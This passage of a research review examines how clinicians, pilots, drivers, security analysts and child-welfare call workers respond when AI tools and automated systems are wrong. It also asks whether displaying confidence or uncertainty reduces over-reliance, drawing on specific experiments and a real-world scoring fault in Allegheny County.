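Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 mammograms. The figures in the table imply that the very experienced radiologists were right on about 71% and the inexperienced ones on about 62%. The inexperienced group did worse than copying because they were wrong about a fifth of the time even when the suggestion was right.

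Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misread by themselves. This matters because a wrong suggestion may coincide with a hard case. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), 69 physicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, but so were physicians who saw no AI output, because those cases were harder. Difficulty is less likely to explain a drop as large as the inexperienced radiologists' 60 points, especially since the mammogram AI was simulated and its errors did not have to fall on hard cases. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, considers the mammogram experiment strong on its own terms but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, since no real tool was involved.

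In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and in 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance.

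### Tools that display a score

Thomas Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that displaying the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. In a more recent experiment, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham used a commercial tool that displays something similar, a score for each suspicious region it marks. The team published its results in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes them. Ten readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided and used the tool six weeks later. It displayed only regions that scored at least 10 out of 100.

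On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, so a typical reader missed four or five more of the 14. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixated slightly less often and more briefly on these cases when they used the tool. On the 14 healthy mammograms where the tool raised a false alarm, readers cleared 39% with the tool, up from 21% without it.

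Calibrating the displayed scores would have done little to prevent the missed cancers, because the tool shows no score for a region it doesn't mark. The scores may have helped with the false alarms. On one healthy mammogram, where the tool showed scores of 35, 35 and 10, two of the ten readers raised a false alarm, compared with six without the tool. But the experiment had no version of the tool without scores, so it can't show whether the scores made the difference. Cancers made up two-thirds of the test set, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer in ordinary screening. Readers may behave differently when they expect to find cancer so often.

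There is even less evidence on how clinicians respond to a language model's confidence. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Combining a probability with one's own opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists chest X-rays to read with the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities for possible findings, both or neither. The histories improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's probabilities did not, on average. The paper's August 2026 version reports the same result.

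Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's probabilities too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of their own opinions. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist and a tool each look at an X-ray and put the chance at 60%. If their evidence were independent, each opinion would multiply the odds by 6, and the combined chance would be 90%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on the image, the tool has added nothing and the chance is still 60%. Giving the tool too little weight does the most harm when the two disagree, because the radiologist then stays too close to her first opinion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found, in a separate experiment, that people gave AI advice too little weight.

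Calibration alone doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show how much the tool's evidence overlaps with the radiologist's. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The tool's uncertainty would then still matter for assigning cases, even if no clinician saw it.

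### Biased models with explanations

In a study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. Clinicians read cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Two cases without AI set the baseline, McKnight's Senior Living reports.

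Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw a standard model with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points, about two and a half times as much, when they saw a systematically biased model, and explanations did not undo the harm.

The experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023, and current tools may give quite different explanations. The experiment remains good evidence that clinicians can look at an explanation from a faulty model and still accept the model's prediction. A hospital that relies on explanations as a safeguard would need to test them with deliberately faulty readings.

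### What agreement with the tool hides

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), show how much the agreement rate leaves out. They applied 14 measures to four experiments in which clinicians gave a first answer, saw a tool's reading and then gave a final answer. The paper reports 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but the samples it describes add up to 314 clinicians.

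In the four experiments, radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans, doctors classified heartbeat patterns on ECGs, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and specialists and trainees assessed endoscopy videos of the gut.

| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 12 | 21 | 7 | 274 |
| Tool's accuracy | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Final answers that agree with the tool | 71% | 79% | 72% | 81% |
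| Cases where clinicians switched to the tool's answer | 3% | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Tool's errors repeated in final answers | 32% | 71% | 13% | 45% |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.59 | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The agreement rates for knee MRI and spine X-ray are almost the same, but the orthopaedists switched to the tool's answer about six times as often as the radiologists did. When the radiologists agreed with the tool, they had usually reached the same answer before seeing its output.

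The row on repeated errors, calculated from the paper's figures for agreement, shared errors and tool accuracy, varies even more. Final answers repeated about 71% of the tool's errors on the ECGs and 45% in endoscopy, although the agreement rates were similar, at 79% and 81%. The doctors reading the ECGs had already made most of the mistakes they ended up sharing with the tool, so the higher figure does not mean that it misled them on most of its errors. They were right on only 56% of the ECGs before seeing its advice, and most of their switches were to right answers.

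The two bias rows are the odds ratios described earlier; "self-anchoring bias" is another name for conservatism bias. Campagner and colleagues give the formulas in full and use all cases as the total. In three of the experiments, clinicians rejected right advice more readily than they accepted wrong advice. This was most extreme among the knee radiologists, who hardly ever gave up a right answer for a wrong one but kept their own wrong answer about six times in seven when the tool was right.

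Two further measures try to capture how much the tool changed people's minds. The influence index is the rise in agreement with the tool between the first and final answers, after correcting both for chance. Appropriate influence starts from the share of cases in which the clinician responded well. As in the measure that Fregosi and colleagues used, this includes suitable changes in confidence when she and the tool agreed. Campagner and colleagues then compare this share with what chance would produce:

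appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − observed share) / (1 − share expected by chance).

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. For knee MRI, the observed share was 28% and the share expected by chance was about 55%, which gives a value of −0.59.

This low score may reflect the measure more than the radiologists' behavior. They and the tool were both right in about 65% of final answers. A radiologist who had already rated her confidence 6 out of 6 could not raise it when the tool agreed with her, so the measure counted a sensible response as a failure. The chance figure assumes that confidence always rises or falls, with equal probability. Evaluators should therefore report the switches separately from the changes in confidence.

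Some of the pooled figures are also doubtful. The automation bias for knee MRI is given as 0.02, but the four groups in the sample range from 0.06 to 0.22. Campagner and colleagues report that using the AI prevents one error in every 19 knee scans. But the radiologists' initial accuracy was 79%, so the paper's odds ratio of 1.06 implies a gain of about one percentage point, or one error prevented in roughly 100 scans. The figure of 19 comes from a formula that scales the gain by how much the radiologists differed from one another.

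Agreement is still a poor measure, since the difference in switching does not depend on the disputed figures. But the new measures have not yet been shown to predict anything. Campagner and colleagues compared clinicians with high and low confidence in their own answers, using ratings from the same sessions. The less confident radiologists appeared to benefit more from plain advice on knee MRI, while the more confident orthopaedists appeared to benefit more on spine X-rays. With 12 radiologists and seven orthopaedists, either pattern could be due to chance, and a hospital could not use confidence to predict who would benefit.

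### Experience, order and time pressure

Experience is the best-supported predictor of over-reliance in these studies, and hospitals already know how experienced their staff are without using a questionnaire. Less experienced readers were more easily misled in both the mammogram and the aneurysm experiments. In the ECG experiment, novices switched to the tool's answer in 25% of cases, compared with 6% for experts. The novices still gained more from the advice overall, because they also accepted more of the right answers.

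The endoscopy experiment, which had the largest sample, gives weaker evidence that experience reduces automation bias. The bias was 0.28 for trainees and 0.20 for specialists, with overlapping margins of error, and the two groups improved by almost the same amount. Experience may matter less for spotting a lesion in a short video than for grading a mammogram, but the studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

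Clinicians expect juniors to be at greater risk. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees raised the danger of an AI that is wrong but appears certain. A consultant surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer. The study recorded opinions and did not observe how the interviewees used a tool.

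Whether clinicians answer before or after seeing a tool's output may matter as much as their experience. In Campagner and colleagues' experiments, clinicians committed to an answer before they saw the tool's and seldom abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. In the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, readers had the tool's output while they formed their opinion, and wrong output affected them strongly. Answering first may protect clinicians from wrong advice but also make them less willing to accept correct advice. These studies used different tasks and tools, so a proper test would assign the order at random.

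If the effect is real, a hospital that tested its physicians with the two-step protocol could underestimate over-reliance on the ward, because many products display their reading beside the scan from the start.

Campagner and colleagues report that explanations made clinicians more resistant to right advice in the MRI and ECG experiments, but the order of steps also complicates this conclusion for the ECGs. The doctors reading them saw the explanation after they had responded to the advice, and the figures for explanations appear to count only the changes made after that. Few changes at that stage would be normal even with good explanations, and the researchers had deliberately made 40% of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant. The comparison for knee MRI is cleaner, but the margins of error with and without explanations overlap.

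Time pressure is the least studied of the three, and none of these experiments compared groups with different time limits. But Chen's team found that readers spent 34 seconds on a mammogram with four or more marks and 25 seconds on one with none. A tool that marks more regions to miss fewer cancers could therefore increase the time pressure on its users.

### Overrides in live care

All the experiments so far used past or written cases, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) instead followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans as a hospital system gradually introduced an approved tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

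Radiologists agreed with the tool on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it did not. They rejected 30% of its positive readings at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the positive readings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override the tool.

The fall in rejections could be good or bad. If 90 of every 100 positive readings are right, radiologists who reject 30 must be rejecting at least 20 right ones, so rejecting 12 is probably an improvement. If only 75 are right, radiologists who reject 12 must be accepting at least 13 false alarms, and some patients may receive blood thinners they don't need. To tell which is happening, a hospital needs to know how many of the rejected readings were right, which the override rate doesn't measure. The tool may also have improved between the first year and the second.

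Over the same period, the number of scans grew by 16% and the monthly number per radiologist nearly doubled, while the speed of diagnosis stayed stable. Busier radiologists may have checked the tool less, but they had also had longer to learn when it was right. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring about large harms, but mortality is an insensitive measure of errors because most patients would survive a false alarm and some would survive a missed clot.

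Clots that a tool misses are even harder to study because, as with closed security alerts, there may be no further check. Chen's team found the largest harm in cases where the tool had missed the disease.

### The nearest test of predictive validity

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the public data from Agarwal and colleagues' experiments to ask which radiologists benefit from AI. The data cover 227 radiologists and 324 patients. From each radiologist's unaided readings, Martin measured accuracy, judged against a panel of five experts, and the gap between the radiologist's average confidence in her answers and her accuracy.

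Martin then tested whether these scores predicted how much a radiologist's accuracy changed with AI. He calculated the scores for each patient without that patient's data, to keep them separate from the outcome. The table gives the change in benefit, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation difference in each score, with 95% intervals.

| Scores in the model | Higher unaided accuracy | Smaller confidence gap |
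|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.34 (−0.68 to 0.00) | – |
| Confidence gap only | – | −0.01 (−0.34 to 0.33) |
| Both | −0.69 (−1.17 to −0.20) | 0.49 (0.06 to 0.93) |

The confidence gap alone did not predict how much radiologists gained from the AI, but among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more. The gap and accuracy scores are closely related, and the figures in the table imply a correlation of about 0.7. Radiologists with small gaps tend to be accurate, and accurate radiologists have less room to improve, so the two effects cancel out unless the analysis separates them. The result makes sense because a radiologist who knows how often she is right can better judge when to defer to the tool.

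The evidence is fragile. When Martin replaced the gap with a ten-bin expected calibration error for the radiologist's own probabilities, the effect fell to 0.36, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.97. Giving every radiologist equal weight left the effect at 0.50 but widened the interval just enough to include zero. Only one of the three experiments in the data showed a clear effect by itself. In that experiment, the radiologists saw the AI's predictions when they looked at the same X-rays a second time, so some of the gain may have come from looking again. Martin did not register the analysis in advance.

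Even if the result holds up, the effect is small, and it concerns the radiologists' confidence in themselves. They all used the same AI, so the data can't show whether a better-calibrated tool would have led to better decisions. Accuracy, which rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, was also measured over all cases, so a radiologist could improve on the many cases where the AI was right and still follow it on most of its errors.

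Researchers could address this last problem without recruiting anyone, because the public data include both the AI's predictions and the experts' answers. They could repeat the analysis using only the findings the AI got wrong and test whether radiologists with smaller confidence gaps were less likely to follow the AI's predictions.

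## Evidence from aviation, driving, security monitoring and child protection

As in medicine, no study in these fields appears to have tested whether a calibration, uncertainty or trust score taken beforehand predicts what people do when a machine is wrong. But pilots, drivers, security analysts and child-protection workers work in very different conditions. For example, a pilot finds out within seconds whether a response has worked, while an analyst who closes an alert may never find out if that was the right decision. Comparing these fields gives some idea of when displaying a machine's confidence can make people safer.

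### Aviation

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published in 2006, in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other half saw its confidence, updated during the flight.

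Pilots who saw the current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can require opposite control inputs, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis may make the problem worse.

A pilot who knows only the overall reliability is like a physician using Tool A, who sees the same 80% on every scan. The changing display let pilots tell one reading from another, as Tool B's does, so the gain presumably came from discrimination. The experiment used one network and did not compare a well-calibrated display with a badly calibrated one. Both results are also group averages, so they don't show that the pilots with the most precise estimates had the fewest stalls.

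In an earlier icing experiment, Sarter compared a status display, which described the icing, with a command display, which recommended a response. Compared with having no decision aid, pilots handled the icing better with either display when the information was accurate and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. The study therefore recommends status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot who reads "ice on the tailplane" still has to choose a response, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving.

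### Driving

In a conditionally automated car, the driver may watch a video but must take over when the car requests it. Takeover time is the time from this request to the start of manual driving, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* treats it as the minimum warning a car must give. The car acts on its own interpretation of the road until the driver takes over, so relying on it means leaving the automation on and looking elsewhere.

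Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, had 34 drivers do a visual search task on a tablet during a 20-minute simulated motorway journey. One group also saw an image of a beating heart on the instrument panel. Its rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog reduced visibility, and the screen flashed red at each increase. Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

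At the most dangerous moment, drivers with the display were on average 2.77 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.64 seconds for drivers without it. They also swerved less sharply. Yet they took over only slightly sooner, after 2.09 seconds instead of 2.36, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit probably came from knowing what was around them. In the last 40 seconds before the request, they cut the share of time they spent looking at the tablet by 22 percentage points from the previous 40 seconds, when visibility was good. The other drivers could see the same fog but hardly changed where they looked.

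Drivers with the display reported more effort and solved fewer search tasks even in clear weather. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display.

The heart rate was also an unrealistically good signal. Kunze and colleagues calculated it from the visibility, and the car's only failure came when the rate was at its highest. A real car might show its driver high uncertainty every day but fail only once a year. It might also fail while its displayed uncertainty was low. Drivers who had learned to look away whenever the heart beat slowly could then be worse off than drivers with no display, much as mammogram readers missed more of the cancers that their tool had not marked.

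Drivers may also ignore a display of uncertainty when they have something more interesting to watch. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) tracked drivers' gaze in a simulator while short documentaries played on a transparent screen in front of them. The study had 215 participants in four groups, and 209 provided usable gaze data. The displayed uncertainty came from the ratings of 18 experts, who had watched film of the 14-minute drive and judged how difficult each moment was.

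| What drivers saw | Average time looking at the video (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Video only | 7.9 |
| Video with coloured bars for uncertainty | 8.5 |
| Video that cut out when uncertainty was high | 6.3 |
| Both bars and interruptions | 5.9 |

The bars alone did not reduce the time people spent looking at the video. Interrupting the video did, and people in those groups looked at it less even while it was playing. The drivers in the fog experiment may have responded to their display because it flashed, or because a search task is easier to abandon than a documentary. Gerber and colleagues measured where people looked, not how they took over driving, so it is unknown how many crashes the interruptions would prevent.

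### Trust ratings and takeovers

Trust ratings would have been a poor guide to the safety of two other displays, both tested in 2013. Johannes Beller and colleagues showed drivers an uncertain face when the situation was unclear, which gave drivers more time before a collision when the automation failed. Tove Helldin and colleagues showed the car's ability as a row of seven bars. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers with the bars took over faster than those without, despite having looked away from the road for longer. Gerber and colleagues report that trust rose in Beller's experiment and fell in Helldin's. A car maker that chose displays by how much drivers trusted the car would have favoured the face and might have rejected the bars, although both improved a measure of safety.

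Trust and behaviour change together when conditions differ sharply. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people completed simulated drives of about 15 minutes each and rated their trust in the system eight times per drive, on a scale from 1 to 7. The low-risk drive had sunshine and a reliable car. The high-risk drive had heavy rain, small swerves towards the lane marking, and a threat to withhold half of the participants' payment if they drove badly.

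| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of gaze on the video rather than the driving | 42% | 27% |

These averages do not show whether a driver's trust rating forecasts that driver's behaviour. Ebinger and colleagues did not report whether the people whose trust fell most also took over most. They note that some earlier driving studies found a correlation between trust and monitoring and others did not. Kunze and colleagues found that drivers who glanced at the road or instruments one extra time every five seconds gave trust ratings about 6 points lower out of 100. But the glances and ratings came from the same drive, so this correlation does not show that ratings forecast later behaviour.

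Trust ratings may also lag behind behaviour. In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third and then recovered gradually. Drivers watched the road more after a swerve, but this faded about as quickly as it had appeared. If that pattern is real, drivers surveyed soon after a fault would still report being wary when they had already gone back to their videos. Ebinger and colleagues caution that their data can't settle whether trust and attention to the road recover at different speeds.

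The car's reliability also affects how people respond to its requests to take over. *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a 2024 editorial, describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which drivers took over sooner when the car had behaved reliably. Drivers have more reason to obey a car that is usually right, and the result runs against the worry that a reliable machine always makes people slow to react.

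### Security monitoring

The evidence on security alerts comes from simulation. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed an alert screen that combines calibrated confidence, uncertainty labels and an escalation threshold that weighs missed attacks against false alarms. They tested it on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network records, with two classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest. They assumed that a missed attack is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so escalating is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%.

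The simulated analysts are fixed thresholds, one for each screen. The table lists the figures for logistic regression before those for the random forest.

| Simulated screen | Escalates at | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 50% | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 | 249,889 / 286,034 |
| Uncalibrated confidence | 70% | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 | 334,185 / 282,771 |
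| Proposed design | 9.1% | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 | 43,256 / 18,777 |

The proposed design cut the cost about sixfold for one classifier and fifteenfold for the other, compared with the label alone. But it differs from the other screens in both its calibrated scores and its far lower threshold. Lowering the threshold would reduce missed attacks with almost any scores, and no simulated analyst applied the 9.1% threshold to uncalibrated ones. The results therefore can't show how much calibration contributed.

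The uncertainty labels never changed a decision. The design's safety rule has analysts escalate any alert marked highly uncertain, meaning its calibrated probability is between 45% and 55%, but all of those alerts are already above the 9.1% threshold for escalation. The harm attributed to uncalibrated confidence also varied by model. Missed attacks rose by 37% with logistic regression but by less than 1% with the random forest, where the total cost fell.

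The comparison omits a simpler strategy, which is to escalate every alert. A team that did this would miss nothing and incur a penalty of 1 for each harmless alert. It would beat the proposed design with logistic regression if the test set held fewer than 43,256 harmless alerts. Real teams don't have time to escalate every alert, and the assumed penalties don't account for that limit.

Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a test with 25 students and 15 practitioners, who would judge the same alerts on all three screens. The test would show whether people accept a recommendation to escalate an alert that is probably harmless, and whether they keep doing so even with 50% more false alarms. It would not isolate the effect of calibration, because the proposed screen changes the confidence, the labels and the recommendation together. Adding a screen with uncalibrated scores and the same recommended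 threshold would fix that.

Little is on record about what analysts themselves want. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, conclude from earlier research that it is still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty that large general-purpose models state. They propose to show analysts several model outputs and interview them about each, but the report has no findings.

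A proposal from two other US national laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos, does specify what a user should receive. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) grades an AI system from 1 to 4 on performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. The performance grade reflects how well people know the system's performance, so a mediocre but thoroughly tested tool can earn a high grade. Level 3 requires a systematic evaluation on the user's kind of task and at least one relevant measure of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires a measurement of how well users do their own work with the system. A tool with an excellent calibration score but no user study would therefore stop at level 3, as would the simulated alert screen. The model comes from a review of earlier theories of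 trust, not a survey of what practitioners ask for. Nobody appears to have tested whether tools with higher grades are safer in use.

### Child protection

Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the people in the case. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

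Some time after the launch, the county discovered a fault that had fed wrong values into the score, often zeros instead of the recorded values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the rest formed a natural experiment with real families and trained staff who did not know about the fault.

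Workers noticed many of the cases whose displayed score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated about the same share of cases that should have carried the mandatory label regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

They were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled so by mistake, so the mistake made a difference of only about nine percentage points. They declined to investigate the other 43% of mistaken cases, although this required approval. Below the highest scores, there was no comparable sign that they discounted inflated scores. Some of the mistakenly labelled cases were probably close to the cut-off and deserved an investigation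 anyway.

Three features of the work probably made the corrections possible. Workers had heard the call, which the score did not use. They could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. And they had learned to judge cases from those records before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well.

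The screen showed neither an explanation nor the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing them might have helped workers spot the false zeros, or might have led workers to trust the summary and stop opening the records. Everyone used the same screen, so the study can't show which would have happened.

One weakness is that the recalculated scores may include information that the worker's own decision helped to produce. A few of the records changed after the call, for instance when an investigation identified a different adult as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this to matter much less than the fault. They also found that investigators opened a case for more than half of the underrated families in the 11-to-15 band, compared with 15% of the others. However, nobody can check the families whom workers chose not to investigate.

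A calibration score from before the launch would not have revealed the problem, because the developers built the model on past records with the right values, while the live software was reading zeros. A county could have caught the fault by rescoring a sample of live cases from the full records and comparing the two sets of scores.

### When displaying confidence seems to help

| | When the operator learns of a mistake | Time to check | Cost of a miss |
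|---|---|---|---|
| Icing | Within seconds, from how the aircraft responds | Seconds | A stall |
| Automated driving | Within seconds, from the road | Seven seconds after the request in the fog experiment | A collision |
| Security alerts | Possibly never, if the alert is closed | Limited by the queue | An attacker who stays undetected |
| Child protection | After an investigation, or when someone calls again | Enough to read the records | A child left in danger |

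Confidence displays improved safety in aircraft icing and driving, the two fields with the fastest feedback. Fast feedback may be part of the reason, since a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can feel the mistake and correct it. But these are also the fields where researchers can stage a failure in a simulator and count the results, so the pattern may reflect what is easy to study. No experiment has compared the same display under fast and slow feedback.

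The evidence better supports a different condition, that the operator can do something useful with a warning. A driver can look at the road and a call worker can open the file, which gives each of them evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's reading. A radiologist who doubts a tool often has only the image the tool has already analysed, unless she orders another test. The child-protection study is the strongest evidence here because the decisions were real, but its risk score came with no stated confidence. It shows that independent information can protect people from a machine's errors without any display of uncertainty.

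The uncertainty also has to rise when the machine is about to be wrong, and the operator has to notice in time. The fog experiment was designed to meet both conditions. The results with coloured bars beside the documentaries suggest that operators may not notice, and that interrupting their other task works better than giving them something else to look at. Interruptions are practical when uncertainty is rarely high, but a security analyst who had to stop for every doubtful alert would soon be unable to clear the queue.

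The consequences of a miss determine which errors in the displayed confidence matter. With the consequences assumed for security alerts, the displayed confidence misleads an analyst only if it falls on the wrong side of 9.1%, and an overall calibration error doesn't show whether this has happened.

Support for confidence displays outside medicine thus rests mainly on a few simulator experiments, the clearest of them with 30 pilots and 34 drivers. They compared a display of changing uncertainty with no such display, and none varied how well calibrated the uncertainty display was. No experiment with working staff in security teams or child-protection agencies appears to have tested whether displaying confidence makes their decisions safer.
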